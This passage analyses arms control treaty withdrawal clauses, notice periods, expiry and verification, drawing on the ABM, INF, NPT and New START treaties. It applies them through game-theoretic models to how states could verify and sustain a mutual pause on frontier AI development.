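Many arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its "supreme interests". Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, notes that the departing state decides for itself whether such events have occurred. In practice, it mainly has to give notice and explain its reasons.

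The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. In December 2001 the United States gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, without accusing Russia of cheating. According to Finke, President George W. Bush said the treaty prevented his country from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and two days later the United States broke ground for interceptor silos in Alaska.

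Russia had kept to the treaty and lost little at first, because the first interceptors did not go into the silos until 2004. The longer-term effects are harder to judge. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal.

The United States left the INF Treaty for a different stated reason. Since 2014 it had publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. In February 2019 it gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its obligations, because international law lets a state suspend a treaty that its partner has seriously violated. Russia, which denied the charge, suspended its obligations too. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned.

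The notice period therefore did the United States almost no harm. Gathering evidence, consulting allies and trying to change Russia's mind took years, far longer than the notice period. Washington also wanted missiles to counter China, which had never been a party to the treaty, so the Russian breach may not fully explain the decision to leave.

North Korea used the withdrawal clause of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) differently. The treaty bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and a party that wants to leave must give the other members and the United Nations Security Council three months' notice. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, when inspectors were demanding access to two suspect sites. After the United States agreed to talks, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. The talks led to the 1994 freeze.

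In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Finke notes that many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States considers North Korea still in violation of the treaty.

Lawyers can dispute when North Korea's withdrawal took effect, but the notice period had already lost most of its protective value because North Korea had expelled the inspectors the month before it announced its withdrawal and had years of nuclear work behind it. According to Helfer, a departing state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. But someone has to enforce that responsibility, and the Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb.

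### How often do states leave?

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of a little over 200 agreements. She found withdrawal clauses in 70 percent of them and escape clauses in 19 percent. Thirteen agreements, about 6 percent, had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration.

Her sample comes from agreements registered with the United Nations and covers economics, the environment, human rights and security. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the introduction to her book, reports that the typical agreement has a limited duration. More than 80 percent of the economic agreements do, and just over half of the environmental ones. These figures show that exits and end dates are normal in international law, but they don't measure how well such clauses work between military rivals.

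States seldom withdraw from treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. At least one party had withdrawn from 191 (3.5 percent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14 percent for those concluded in the first five years after the Second World War.

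Many of these exits had little to do with a breakdown in cooperation, because governments often leave an old treaty when they join its replacement. But the count omits threats to leave, which can change a treaty even if no state leaves. Withdrawals from international organisations are also rare, and Good Authority's *good to know exiting an international organization* finds that they have not become more frequent over the last 10 to 15 years.

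These rates don't apply well to a deal between two great powers. Helfer excludes two-party treaties, partly because one party's departure ends them, and notes that withdrawals from them are much more numerous. The nuclear superpowers' record is worse than his percentages. Every treaty in which the United States and Russia or the Soviet Union limited their missiles or missile defences has now ended. The ABM and INF treaties ended through withdrawal, and the others expired or were replaced.

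### Does an easy exit weaken a promise?

The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that escape clauses help governments conclude trade agreements because nobody can foresee every political shock. In the earlier example, a state gains 3 from its rival's restraint and loses 2 from its own. Suppose that in one year out of ten, an emergency raises that loss to 15. The state's average loss is then 3.3 a year, which is more than it gains, so it refuses to sign.

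If each state may suspend its restraint during its own emergencies, its average loss from restraint falls to 1.8 a year. Its average gain from the rival's restraint falls only to 2.7, because the rival also suspends its restraint one year in ten. Each state then has a net gain of 0.9 a year and a reason to sign. Both may accept stricter limits than they would without the clause.

An escape clause with no penalty would not work, though, because a state could save 2 every year by claiming a permanent emergency. Rosendorff and Milner therefore thought that using the clause should carry a penalty. In the example, any penalty between 2 and 15 would deter false claims and still allow real ones. If the state that escapes pays the other, the payments roughly cancel out over time. In trade, the penalty is compensation or retaliation. Under the 1930 naval treaty, the penalty was that the other parties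 could build more ships too.

Critics worry that exit clauses weaken a treaty after everyone has signed. Helfer quotes one lawyer who called treaty exit "a mask for anarchy". States that expect their partners to leave have less reason to invest in compliance, and an aggressor can leave just when the rules begin to restrain it. In the 1930s Germany, Italy and Japan withdrew from the League of Nations and so avoided even the mild sanctions it had tried to impose.

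But omitting an exit clause does not stop a determined state from leaving. The United Nations Charter has no withdrawal clause, yet Indonesia left in 1965. The Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization after the Second World War, although its rules gave them no right to do so. These states all returned within a few years, and the organisations treated them as if they had only stopped taking part. A country that had used its absence to build a forbidden weapon could not reverse its departure so easily.

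For a state worried about secret cheating, the right to leave is probably more useful than dangerous, because the complying state is the one that needs a way out. A secret cheat has little reason to leave, since the agreement restrains its rival while it stays in. Russia, for example, had no obvious reason to leave the INF Treaty while the treaty still prevented the United States from deploying similar missiles in Europe.

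A withdrawal clause helps a rival that makes every preparation the agreement permits and then leaves openly. Japan began designing the *Yamato* in 1934, when a treaty still prohibited it from building such a ship but not from designing one. A complying state can anticipate such a withdrawal only if it monitors preparations as well as violations, and even then it may have no grounds for complaint.

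### How long should the notice be?

Long notice periods are supposed to protect states against such surprises. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that they discourage sudden opportunistic exits and so encourage states to join.

The notice period can also hurt a state whose rival has cheated. In the first section's example, a state took five months to discover cheating and two to restart its own work. The table compares its losses when the rival prepares lawfully and then withdraws with those when the rival cheats in secret. As before, the state loses one month of lead for each month of delay, and it can prepare to restart during the notice period.

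| Notice period | Months lost if a fully prepared rival leaves openly | Months lost if the rival cheats and the complying state must give notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 7 |
| 1 month | 1 | 7 |
| 2 months | 0 | 7 |
| 4 months | 0 | 9 |
| 6 months | 0 | 11 |
| 12 months | 0 | 17 |

The best notice period here is two months, the time the complying state needs to restart. A shorter period would let a prepared rival leave before the complying state is ready, and a longer one would keep the complying state bound for extra months by a promise its rival is breaking. If the agreement also prohibited preparations during the notice period, the complying state would lose two more months to a prepared rival, and no length of notice would prevent this.

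Notice periods vary widely. Koremenos and Nau (2010) analysed 86 international agreements in *Exit, No Exit*. Four months, the notice that Finke proposes for an AI agreement, is at the 28th percentile of their sample, so most are longer. The NPT, the Biological Weapons Convention and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, require only three months. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, requires a year and keeps a state bound while it is fighting a war. States that depend on these weapons for their security seem less willing to accept long notice periods.

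A long notice period may also preserve little more than formal membership. Under the Paris climate agreement, no party could start to withdraw for three years, and withdrawal then took another year. President Donald Trump announced the American withdrawal in June 2017, but it took effect only in November 2020, long after his administration had stopped carrying out the agreement. The delay did make it easier for his successor to rejoin a few months later.

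If the agreement also allowed immediate suspension after a serious breach, a complying state that could prove the breach would lose seven months whatever the notice period. But a cheater could use the same right by making a false accusation, so the parties would need some way to judge accusations quickly.

### Agreements with an end date

An expiry date can let a state leave a treaty without accusing another party of breaking it. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It would last until at least the end of 1936 and then continue unless one party had given two years' notice. Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as the American and British ones, gave notice in December 1934.

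The others therefore had two years to prepare, and Britain began building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the treaty ended. Both sides had used the notice period to get ready for a new race, which kept Britain from falling far behind but also meant that the race resumed at once.

The Washington treaty continued unless a state gave notice, so a suspicious state had to act to leave it, whereas the SALT I interim agreement would end on its own after five years. In that agreement, signed in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers while they negotiated a permanent treaty. The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers. American leaders could accept this partly because it was temporary, and because the United States had more bombers and was ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile.

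When the freeze expired in October 1977, the two governments had not finished the next treaty. Each announced separately that it would keep observing the limits if the other did. This worked reasonably well because each side could still count the other's launchers by satellite, and neither government needed its legislature to approve a new agreement. But the limits did not cover warheads, and both sides kept adding them.

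### Renewal without a fresh check

An end date limits a complying state's exposure only if the state might let the agreement end. Suppose an agreement lasts a year at a time and a rival starts to cheat just after a renewal. If an inspection before each renewal has an even chance of exposing the cheating, the cheating lasts two years on average. If the chance is only one in ten, the average rises to ten years. These figures assume that nobody discovers the cheating in any other way.

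If the parties renew out of habit, without an inspection, the expiry date gives no more protection than having no end date at all.

New START came close to this kind of renewal. It took effect in 2011 for ten years, and the parties could extend it once, for up to five more. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could visit bases and count the warheads on selected missiles, but both sides stopped the visits in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021, two days before the treaty was due to expire, they extended it for the full five years.

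Each side could still monitor the other by satellite, and they still exchanged data and notifications about their forces. The Biden administration had only just taken office and reasonably preferred an imperfectly monitored treaty to none. But the inspections never resumed, and satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. A one-year extension, renewable only after inspections resumed, would have given Washington more leverage, though Russia might have rejected it.

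### The end of New START

In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia stopped sending data and refused inspections but said it would stay within the treaty's limits. As Finke notes, it accused the United States of not complying with the treaty. New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and the United States called the move legally invalid. The United States then stopped sending most of its own data.

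Suspending New START suited Russia better than withdrawing would have, because suspension ended foreign inspections on Russian soil while the treaty continued to limit American forces. The United States could have withdrawn with three months' notice but chose to keep the limits. By early 2025, American officials could no longer confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout the previous year, although they did not think Russia had exceeded it by much.

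In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the numerical limits for one year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The offer resembled the parallel promises of 1977, but it included no inspections. The risk to either side would have been fairly small. Both had spare warheads and room for them on existing missiles, so either could have begun to respond within months if it found the other cheating, and the promise would have lapsed after a year anyway.

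Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally accepted it. He wanted "a new, improved and modernized" deal that included China, according to CBN's *Nuclear Arms and Ending Wars in Iran and Ukraine Top the Agenda*. It was reasonable to object to any limit shared only with Russia, because China's arsenal could keep growing even if Russia complied fully. Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said instead that the United States had not accepted because it wanted to keep extra nuclear capability available, in an interview for the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026).

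New START expired on 5 February 2026. Two days later, Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal between the two sides to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). Those six months ended in August without a public replacement. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

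Trump, Putin and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They issued a "peace declaration" and committed themselves to strategic stability, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reported that they also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no limits. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Washington wants China to join the next agreement, but China wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limits.

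## How quickly must cheating be found and answered?

The United States could accept its doubts about Russia's warhead numbers under New START because a small excess would not have changed the military balance. Washington has long judged verification by this standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat.

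Under this test, inspectors may miss a violation that is too small to matter, but they must find a larger one while the complying state can still do something about it. The Arms Control Association's *New START Verification* (2010) used a very similar standard to argue that the United States no longer needed the elaborate inspections of the first START treaty. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) used a stricter standard, which was whether timely remedies could reverse the damage.

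The IAEA sets its deadlines by similar reasoning. It aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn that material into weapon parts in days or weeks. The goal is a year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further.

Finding and answering cheating in time does not require certainty. In his June 1989 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Scowcroft (1989) asked President George H. W. Bush whether a START treaty with "inherent verification uncertainties" suited American interests. Bush signed the treaty two years later. The official START assessment from May 1989 had treated timely countermeasures as a task separate from detection.

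### What happens after detection

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought the arms control debate of his day paid too much attention to detection. Iklé (1960) argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of being caught deters a state only if it fears the consequences will outweigh its gains. He developed the point in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?"

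*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises Iklé's view of how a state can respond once it detects cheating. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public forgets quickly. He thought political and economic sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might care more about other policies than about punishing something already done. That left military responses. A "restorative" response puts the complying state back where it would have been without the agreement. Iklé doubted that this would deter much, because a cheater who expects nothing worse gains if it escapes detection and ends up even if it is caught. A punitive response threatens the cheater with a lasting military disadvantage. But to carry it out, the complying state has to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race, and its rival may doubt that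 it will.

Disputes over evidence can also slow the response. Roberts describes how American allies came to distrust Washington's accusations after it failed to prove that the Soviet Union and its partners had used toxins in Asia. He adds that some governments find it easier to argue about evidence than to act on it. In a two-country AI agreement, the complying state could restart its own laboratories without persuading anyone abroad, but it would need allies if its response relied on sanctions or on cutting off chips.

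### Staying ready to resume

Iklé had a nuclear test ban in mind, and events soon illustrated his concern. The Soviet Union ended the informal test moratorium on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by early November. The United States tested underground within two weeks but did not resume atmospheric testing until the following April. The Soviet explosions were easy to detect, but the United States needed time to decide on its response and prepare it.

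In March 1962 President Kennedy said his government had considered keeping its laboratories on standby for this purpose and had found it impossible. Top scientists would not spend years preparing for an experiment that might never take place. When the Senate considered the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963, the Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore asked for four safeguards:

- an active programme of underground tests, which the treaty allowed
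- modern laboratories that could keep good scientists
- facilities for resuming atmospheric tests promptly
- better means of detecting Soviet violations.

Kennedy accepted them. In the exposure formula, better detection shortens *D*, and test facilities shorten *r*, the time the complying state needs to decide and restart. The permitted work dealt with Kennedy's staffing problem. The United States kept Johnston Island in the Pacific available for atmospheric tests until Congress ended the funding in 1993.

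The safeguards, though, involved continuing work that the treaty might otherwise have ended. The United States carried out hundreds of underground tests over the next three decades, and its readiness to abandon the treaty came partly from this testing. A country that paused frontier AI could stay ready in a similar way, by moving its researchers to safety work and using its data centres to serve customers. But a state that can restart quickly after a breach can also cheat quickly, and its rival cannot easily tell which it is preparing to do.

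### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan turns the old arms control standard into a calculation for AI. The model is meant to test proposals such as Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause together for several years. One country leads, and the other is six months behind. Both stop improving their models but continue safety research. If the follower then secretly resumes, the leader will still be ahead when it restarts as long as

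min(*D* + *r*, *T*) < catch-up time,

where *T* is again the time left before the pause expires.

The follower's catch-up time starts at 12 months. Copying the leader initially supplies 81 percent of its progress and closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month. A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows how much the reliance on copying matters:

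catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

Here *u* is the ratio of the follower's progress from copying to its progress from its own research when the leader stops. If copying supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress, *u* is 4 and catching up takes about twice as long as the lead. If copying supplies 58 percent, catching up takes one and a half times as long as the lead. A follower that copies nothing catches up in exactly the time it was behind.

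The catch-up time starts at 12 months and shrinks the longer both countries comply, because both keep adding chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret programme that begins after a year of compliance starts from the same place as one that begins on the first day, but with twice the research capacity, so it reaches the leader's frozen position in 8.6 months. One that begins after two years needs 5.7 months.

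An inspection system that takes ten months to expose cheating would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later, even though neither country's models had improved. A treaty could deal with this by requiring faster detection each year or by scheduling an earlier restart.

### What each country gains

The physical model gives the time available. To determine whether the follower would want to cheat, Gan separately uses a game in which each country chooses to pause or advance.

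| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

The scores come from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and control over the future at another 4. If one breaks out and the other fails to respond in time, the cheater gets all the control. Otherwise the two share it equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing lowers a country's score by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. Cooperation is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, and an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

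A complying state that discovers cheating in time can restart and race, which is worth 1.0, or keep waiting, which is worth 0.6. It will restart, so its threat to do so is believable. Restarting is only a restorative response in Iklé's sense, because the cheater ends up in the race that both countries would have had without an agreement. The threat still deters cheating somewhat, because racing is worth 1.5 less to the cheater than continued cooperation.

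But the threat deters cheating only if the race is survivable. The model takes its timetable from a scenario in which a race has an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. If governments believed that figure, the leader would rather let the follower win than join the race, and a follower that knew this would not fear being caught. On those assumptions, no amount of monitoring deters cheating until the two countries have done about six months of safety research, and the agreement then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

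### How much monitoring is enough?

In the game, monitoring produces findings that expose a cheater at random times, averaging *m* a month. If the complying state has *w* months in which a finding is still useful, the chance of discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). With no restart delay, *w* equals the catch-up time.

Monitoring has to be good enough to make cheating no better than compliance on average:

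e^(−*mw*) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−*mw*)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5, which means *m* × *w* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383.

At the start, when *w* is 12 months, the two countries need only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring takes 31 months on average to expose a cheater, but the chance of exposing one in time is still 32 percent, which is enough to deter cheating.

Both countries must also be willing to pay for monitoring. Each pays 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so *m* can be at most about 0.056. The amount of monitoring needed equals this limit when the catch-up time is 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

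| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Each side's payoff after paying for them | Findings a month needed to cut a breakout's success to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 | 0.27 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

After two years, the countries could still buy enough monitoring to deter each other from cheating, but the expense would leave each with 0.70. That is less than the 1.0 each expects from an open race, so cooperation in this example ends.

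### Deterring a breakout and surviving one

The last column of the table applies the model's formula to a different goal, cutting a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent from the 68 percent that bare deterrence allows. This would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what the two countries would pay for. At the model's prices, this much monitoring would cost each country about 5.2, while cooperation gains each only 1.5.

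Even if both countries spent their whole gain from cooperation on monitoring, a breakout at the start of the pause would still succeed about 51 percent of the time. The price of monitoring would have to fall by about 71 percent for them to afford the 10 percent target, and by more later in the pause.

An agreement that would miss two out of three decisive breakouts fails the American standard of effective verification, however well it discourages them. If a government doubts that its rival will calculate as the game assumes, it would want more protection, and the model suggests that inspectors alone could not provide enough.

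Harsher penalties don't close this gap. If sanctions reduced a caught cheater's payoff from 1.0 to zero, a 22 percent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating, so the countries could save money by monitoring less. If they cut monitoring to that level, a breakout would succeed 78 percent of the time. Punishment does deter better than restoration, as Iklé argued, but a complying state gets the full benefit only if it keeps monitoring at the old level.

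### Cheaper monitoring and faster restarts

When cooperation fails depends heavily on how much monitoring costs and how fast the complying state can restart. The table gives the last month in which cooperation holds during a planned 36-month pause.

| Cost of monitoring | No restart delay | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
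| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

At the baseline price, each month of restart delay shortens the agreement by about four months. A country that used measures like the 1963 safeguards to cut its restart time from two months to almost nothing could therefore gain about eight more months of cooperation. The 31.8 months in the top row is a different kind of limit, the point after which the pause will end before a new breakout can succeed.

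If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, cooperation at the baseline price would last only until month 10.9. Slower growth should make cooperation last longer. In the model, catch-up time falls only because research capacity grows, so it would stay near 12 months if a pause also stopped both countries from adding chips. Gan does not model such a freeze, and the two countries would have to verify it as well as the pause.

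The parties can also make cooperation worth more. If the follower matches the leader's safety research, and both sides can verify this, the risk of catastrophe under the agreement falls. Cheating then becomes less tempting, and both countries will pay more for monitoring. In one illustration, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9.

### Rivals that are nearly equal

A follower with strong research of its own is more dangerous than one that depends on copying. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither side will pay for that much at the baseline price, so cooperation cannot begin. At half the price, cooperation can begin, but by the model's formula it lasts only about five months.

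For a follower that copies nothing, the model gives the lead that the other country would need before a pause could start:

- 11.6 months if the follower has the same compute
- 7.3 months if it has half as much
- 4.9 months if it has a quarter as much.

Finke's assumed American lead of seven months would be slightly too short in the second case and more than long enough in the third. China probably copies to some extent, which would give the United States more time, but nobody has measured how much. The 81 percent in the main example is the value that makes the model fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which are another research group's judgments.

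If the two countries are exactly level, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once, so catch-up time is no longer meaningful. Whether an agreement holds then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a lead of six months of full-speed progress is enough to win, no agreement holds at the baseline price. If winning takes a 12-month lead, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes 18 months, until month 22.8.

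The leader may also be the one that cheats. The main example gives the follower a fixed 12 months to discover this, which is generous because the leader's compute is growing too. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, the follower ends up with less time to discover cheating than the leader has, and cooperation again ends at month 12.4. A Chinese government that expected to be behind throughout a pause would have good reason to ask for stricter monitoring of American laboratories than the follower's catch-up time alone would justify.

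### Ending the pause before the follower catches up

Keeping the pause short is another way to protect the leader under the exposure condition. If the pause is shorter than the catch-up time, the leader will still be ahead when the pause ends, even if it never discovers that the follower has cheated since the first day. A nine-month pause would satisfy the condition at the start, with a month to spare if the leader then needed two months to restart.

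A leader can stay ahead of a cheating rival and still lose much of its lead. In the simpler version of the model, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a follower closes about 69 percent of the capability gap after cheating for six months and about 88 percent after nine. Two consecutive six-month pauses with no check between them expose the leader as much as one 12-month pause.

The leader's government must also actually resume dangerous research on schedule, even if it has no evidence of cheating and its rival has complied fully and wants the pause to continue. Its research must then advance at least as fast as the follower's would without copying. That is not very demanding in the main example, where the follower without copying runs at only 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same date and level of capability.

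Because of that slow pace, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the stationary leader after a year but does not keep its lead. The leader restarts on schedule with three years' worth of extra chips and is still the first to build AI that outperforms top human experts in every field, in month 39.6. If all that matters is reaching that stage first, the follower gains nothing from the two years of cheating after it overtakes the leader. The breakout succeeds in this case only if the follower can use its temporary lead for something lasting before the pause ends.

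A short pause protects a complying follower less than a complying leader. The follower starts behind, and if the leader cheats, the pause's end date only limits how much further behind it falls.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan says that no evidence guides the choice of values for survival and control, and small changes to the payoffs affect how long cooperation lasts. If an unanswered breakout were worth a little over 3.9 instead of 3.2, cooperation would fail from the first day at the baseline price of monitoring. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of control in an open race instead of 50 percent, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would end in month 10.8.

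The model also assumes that every finding is true and that both governments accept it. Real inspectors would raise false alarms, and a complying state that restarted after one would end an agreement its rival was keeping. The countries in the game choose once per review period and have no reputation to protect, which may make cooperation look harder than it is. The model includes the money and effort that monitoring takes but leaves out the secrets that inspection can reveal, which may be the main reason states refuse it.

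The month in which cooperation ends is therefore not a forecast. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because in every case that began with some time to respond, less time remained after two years.

### How soon could inspectors check AI work?

A rate such as 0.03 or 0.19 findings a month applies only if inspectors have working methods. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify detailed rules about what happens inside data centres, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort, and perhaps sooner. Satellites and intelligence agencies can reveal large-scale activity, such as new data centres and power plants, but not what the chips are computing.

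One scheme in the report would require states to install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and build another data centre that both sides had checked and trusted. The trusted centre would run the computations needed to test compliance without exposing private material. The designers would first have to finish the hardware, and then each state would have to satisfy itself that the other had not tampered with any of it.

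The five-year estimate already allows for some difficult conditions. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread a large training run across distant sites with little loss of efficiency, so small data centres need checking as well as large ones. They also assume that better algorithms may greatly increase what a given amount of compute can do. Limits on AI in weapons and other mobile devices look much harder to verify, and they expect only limited success with these even after five years.

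Other researchers broadly agree that much of the technology is not ready. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California research group that favours halting the most advanced AI work, found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical methods were not yet feasible. A RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, also from 2025, described six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in chips to programmes for whistleblowers. It warned that many of the technologies had not yet been built or stress-tested.

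The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report adds that greater access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors allowed to enter data centres, examine the equipment and question the staff could start work much sooner than the special hardware could. But they would mostly be checking sites they already knew about. How soon a hidden data centre was found would still depend on intelligence agencies, records of chip sales, electricity use and people willing to talk, and none of these produces findings at a guaranteed rate.

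## Which AI commitments can be undone if the rival cheats?

A state that discovers cheating can usually stop complying at once. Whether that is enough depends on what the cheater keeps after discovery and whether the complying state can regain its position by resuming what it gave up.

| Commitment | What the cheater keeps | Can the complying state regain its position by resuming? |
|---|---|---|
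| Telling the rival about serious AI incidents | What it learned from the other side's reports | Yes, almost at once, though it cannot take back reports it has sent |
| Exchanging methods for testing AI systems | The methods it received | Largely, by withholding new methods and replacing the tests it shared |
| Keeping humans in control of nuclear and other military decisions | Experience with automated systems, and whatever it gained by using them | Yes, given time to build its own systems, but not after a successful attack |
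| Limiting the deployment of AI systems | Customers, income and data | Mostly, because it can switch on models it already has |
| Capping the compute used in training | The trained model | Only after training a comparable model |
| Halting capability research | New methods and more practised staff | Slowly, from the point where it stopped |
| Opening data centres to inspection | Secrets its inspectors learned | It can bar inspectors at once, but the secrets are out |

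These judgements apply to typical cases, and details can change them. For example, a rival that breaks a deployment limit by selling a forbidden chatbot can withdraw it, but if it publishes the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies.

The commitments at the top of the table are safe to try but do little to slow a race. The caps and halts lower down would restrain rivals much more, but a complying state would have more trouble recovering if its rival cheated.

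A government that promises to keep military decisions under human control can remove launch software as quickly as it installed it, but outsiders might not learn that the software existed until it had fired a weapon. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) suggests that for technologies like AI, states may do better to manage behaviour than to limit capabilities, because they can observe the effects of an action without examining the software behind it. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state can then respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for a minor cyberattack but not for a nuclear launch.

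### What a state cannot take back

Training a model produces a large file of numbers called weights. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch workers cut a missile in two, but a state that deletes its weights in front of inspectors may have another copy elsewhere. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied data. Running one copy of a model also takes far fewer chips than training it, so a cheater could keep using the model after losing the data centre that produced it.

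*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping a model's weights at a few monitored sites, with security strong enough to stop the developer's own staff from removing them. This could help with models that both sides know about, but not with one that a state trained in secret.

Model weights lose value with age. If the complying state resumes training and soon produces a better model, the cheater's forbidden model becomes outdated. The cheater then keeps an advantage only if it has used the model for something with lasting effects, such as speeding up its own research or breaking into military networks. It is unclear whether a lead of a few months would be decisive.

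Research insights are harder to contain than weights because a researcher can carry them in her head. Harack and colleagues think governing algorithms would require controls on people, and monitoring everyone relevant is probably infeasible. A halt to capability research is therefore hard to check as well as hard to reverse. Because insights leak, the complying state may recover some of the loss. Once it knows that a new method works, it can try to work out the method on its own, hire someone who knows it, or steal it.

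Know-how leaks less easily, because much of it comes from practice. During a secret breach, the cheater's engineers keep learning how to run large training jobs, while the complying state's engineers do other work or leave. The complying state can restart its data centres by order, but its engineers will still lack the experience they would have gained in the meantime.

### When inspection itself endangers a state

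The loss in the last row of the table reflects the transparency–security trade-off described in the first section. A state can suffer it even if its rival obeys every limit on AI. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this trade-off is the main obstacle to arms control in general.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, monitoring can deter cheating if

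[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and *τ* is the chance that the monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the gain from the deal, which is the most the other side can offer as a reward for compliance. *G* is how much better off a cheater is if it succeeds than if it is caught, and *k* is the cost of the secret work. The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose when the deal ends, and the right side is what it can expect to win.

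With invented values of 10 for *S*, 30 for *G* and 0.5 for *k*, monitors need at least a 44 percent chance of catching secret arming if it has a 20 percent chance of success per period. If the chance of success rises to 30 percent, they need at least a 79 percent chance of catching it. Inspection must therefore be more intrusive when a technology lets a cheater succeed quickly.

Openness also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. Suppose inspections reach that limit when they can catch 60 percent of attempts. A deal is then possible in the first case, with detection between 44 and 60 percent, but not in the second, even though both states would prefer a deal to an arms race.

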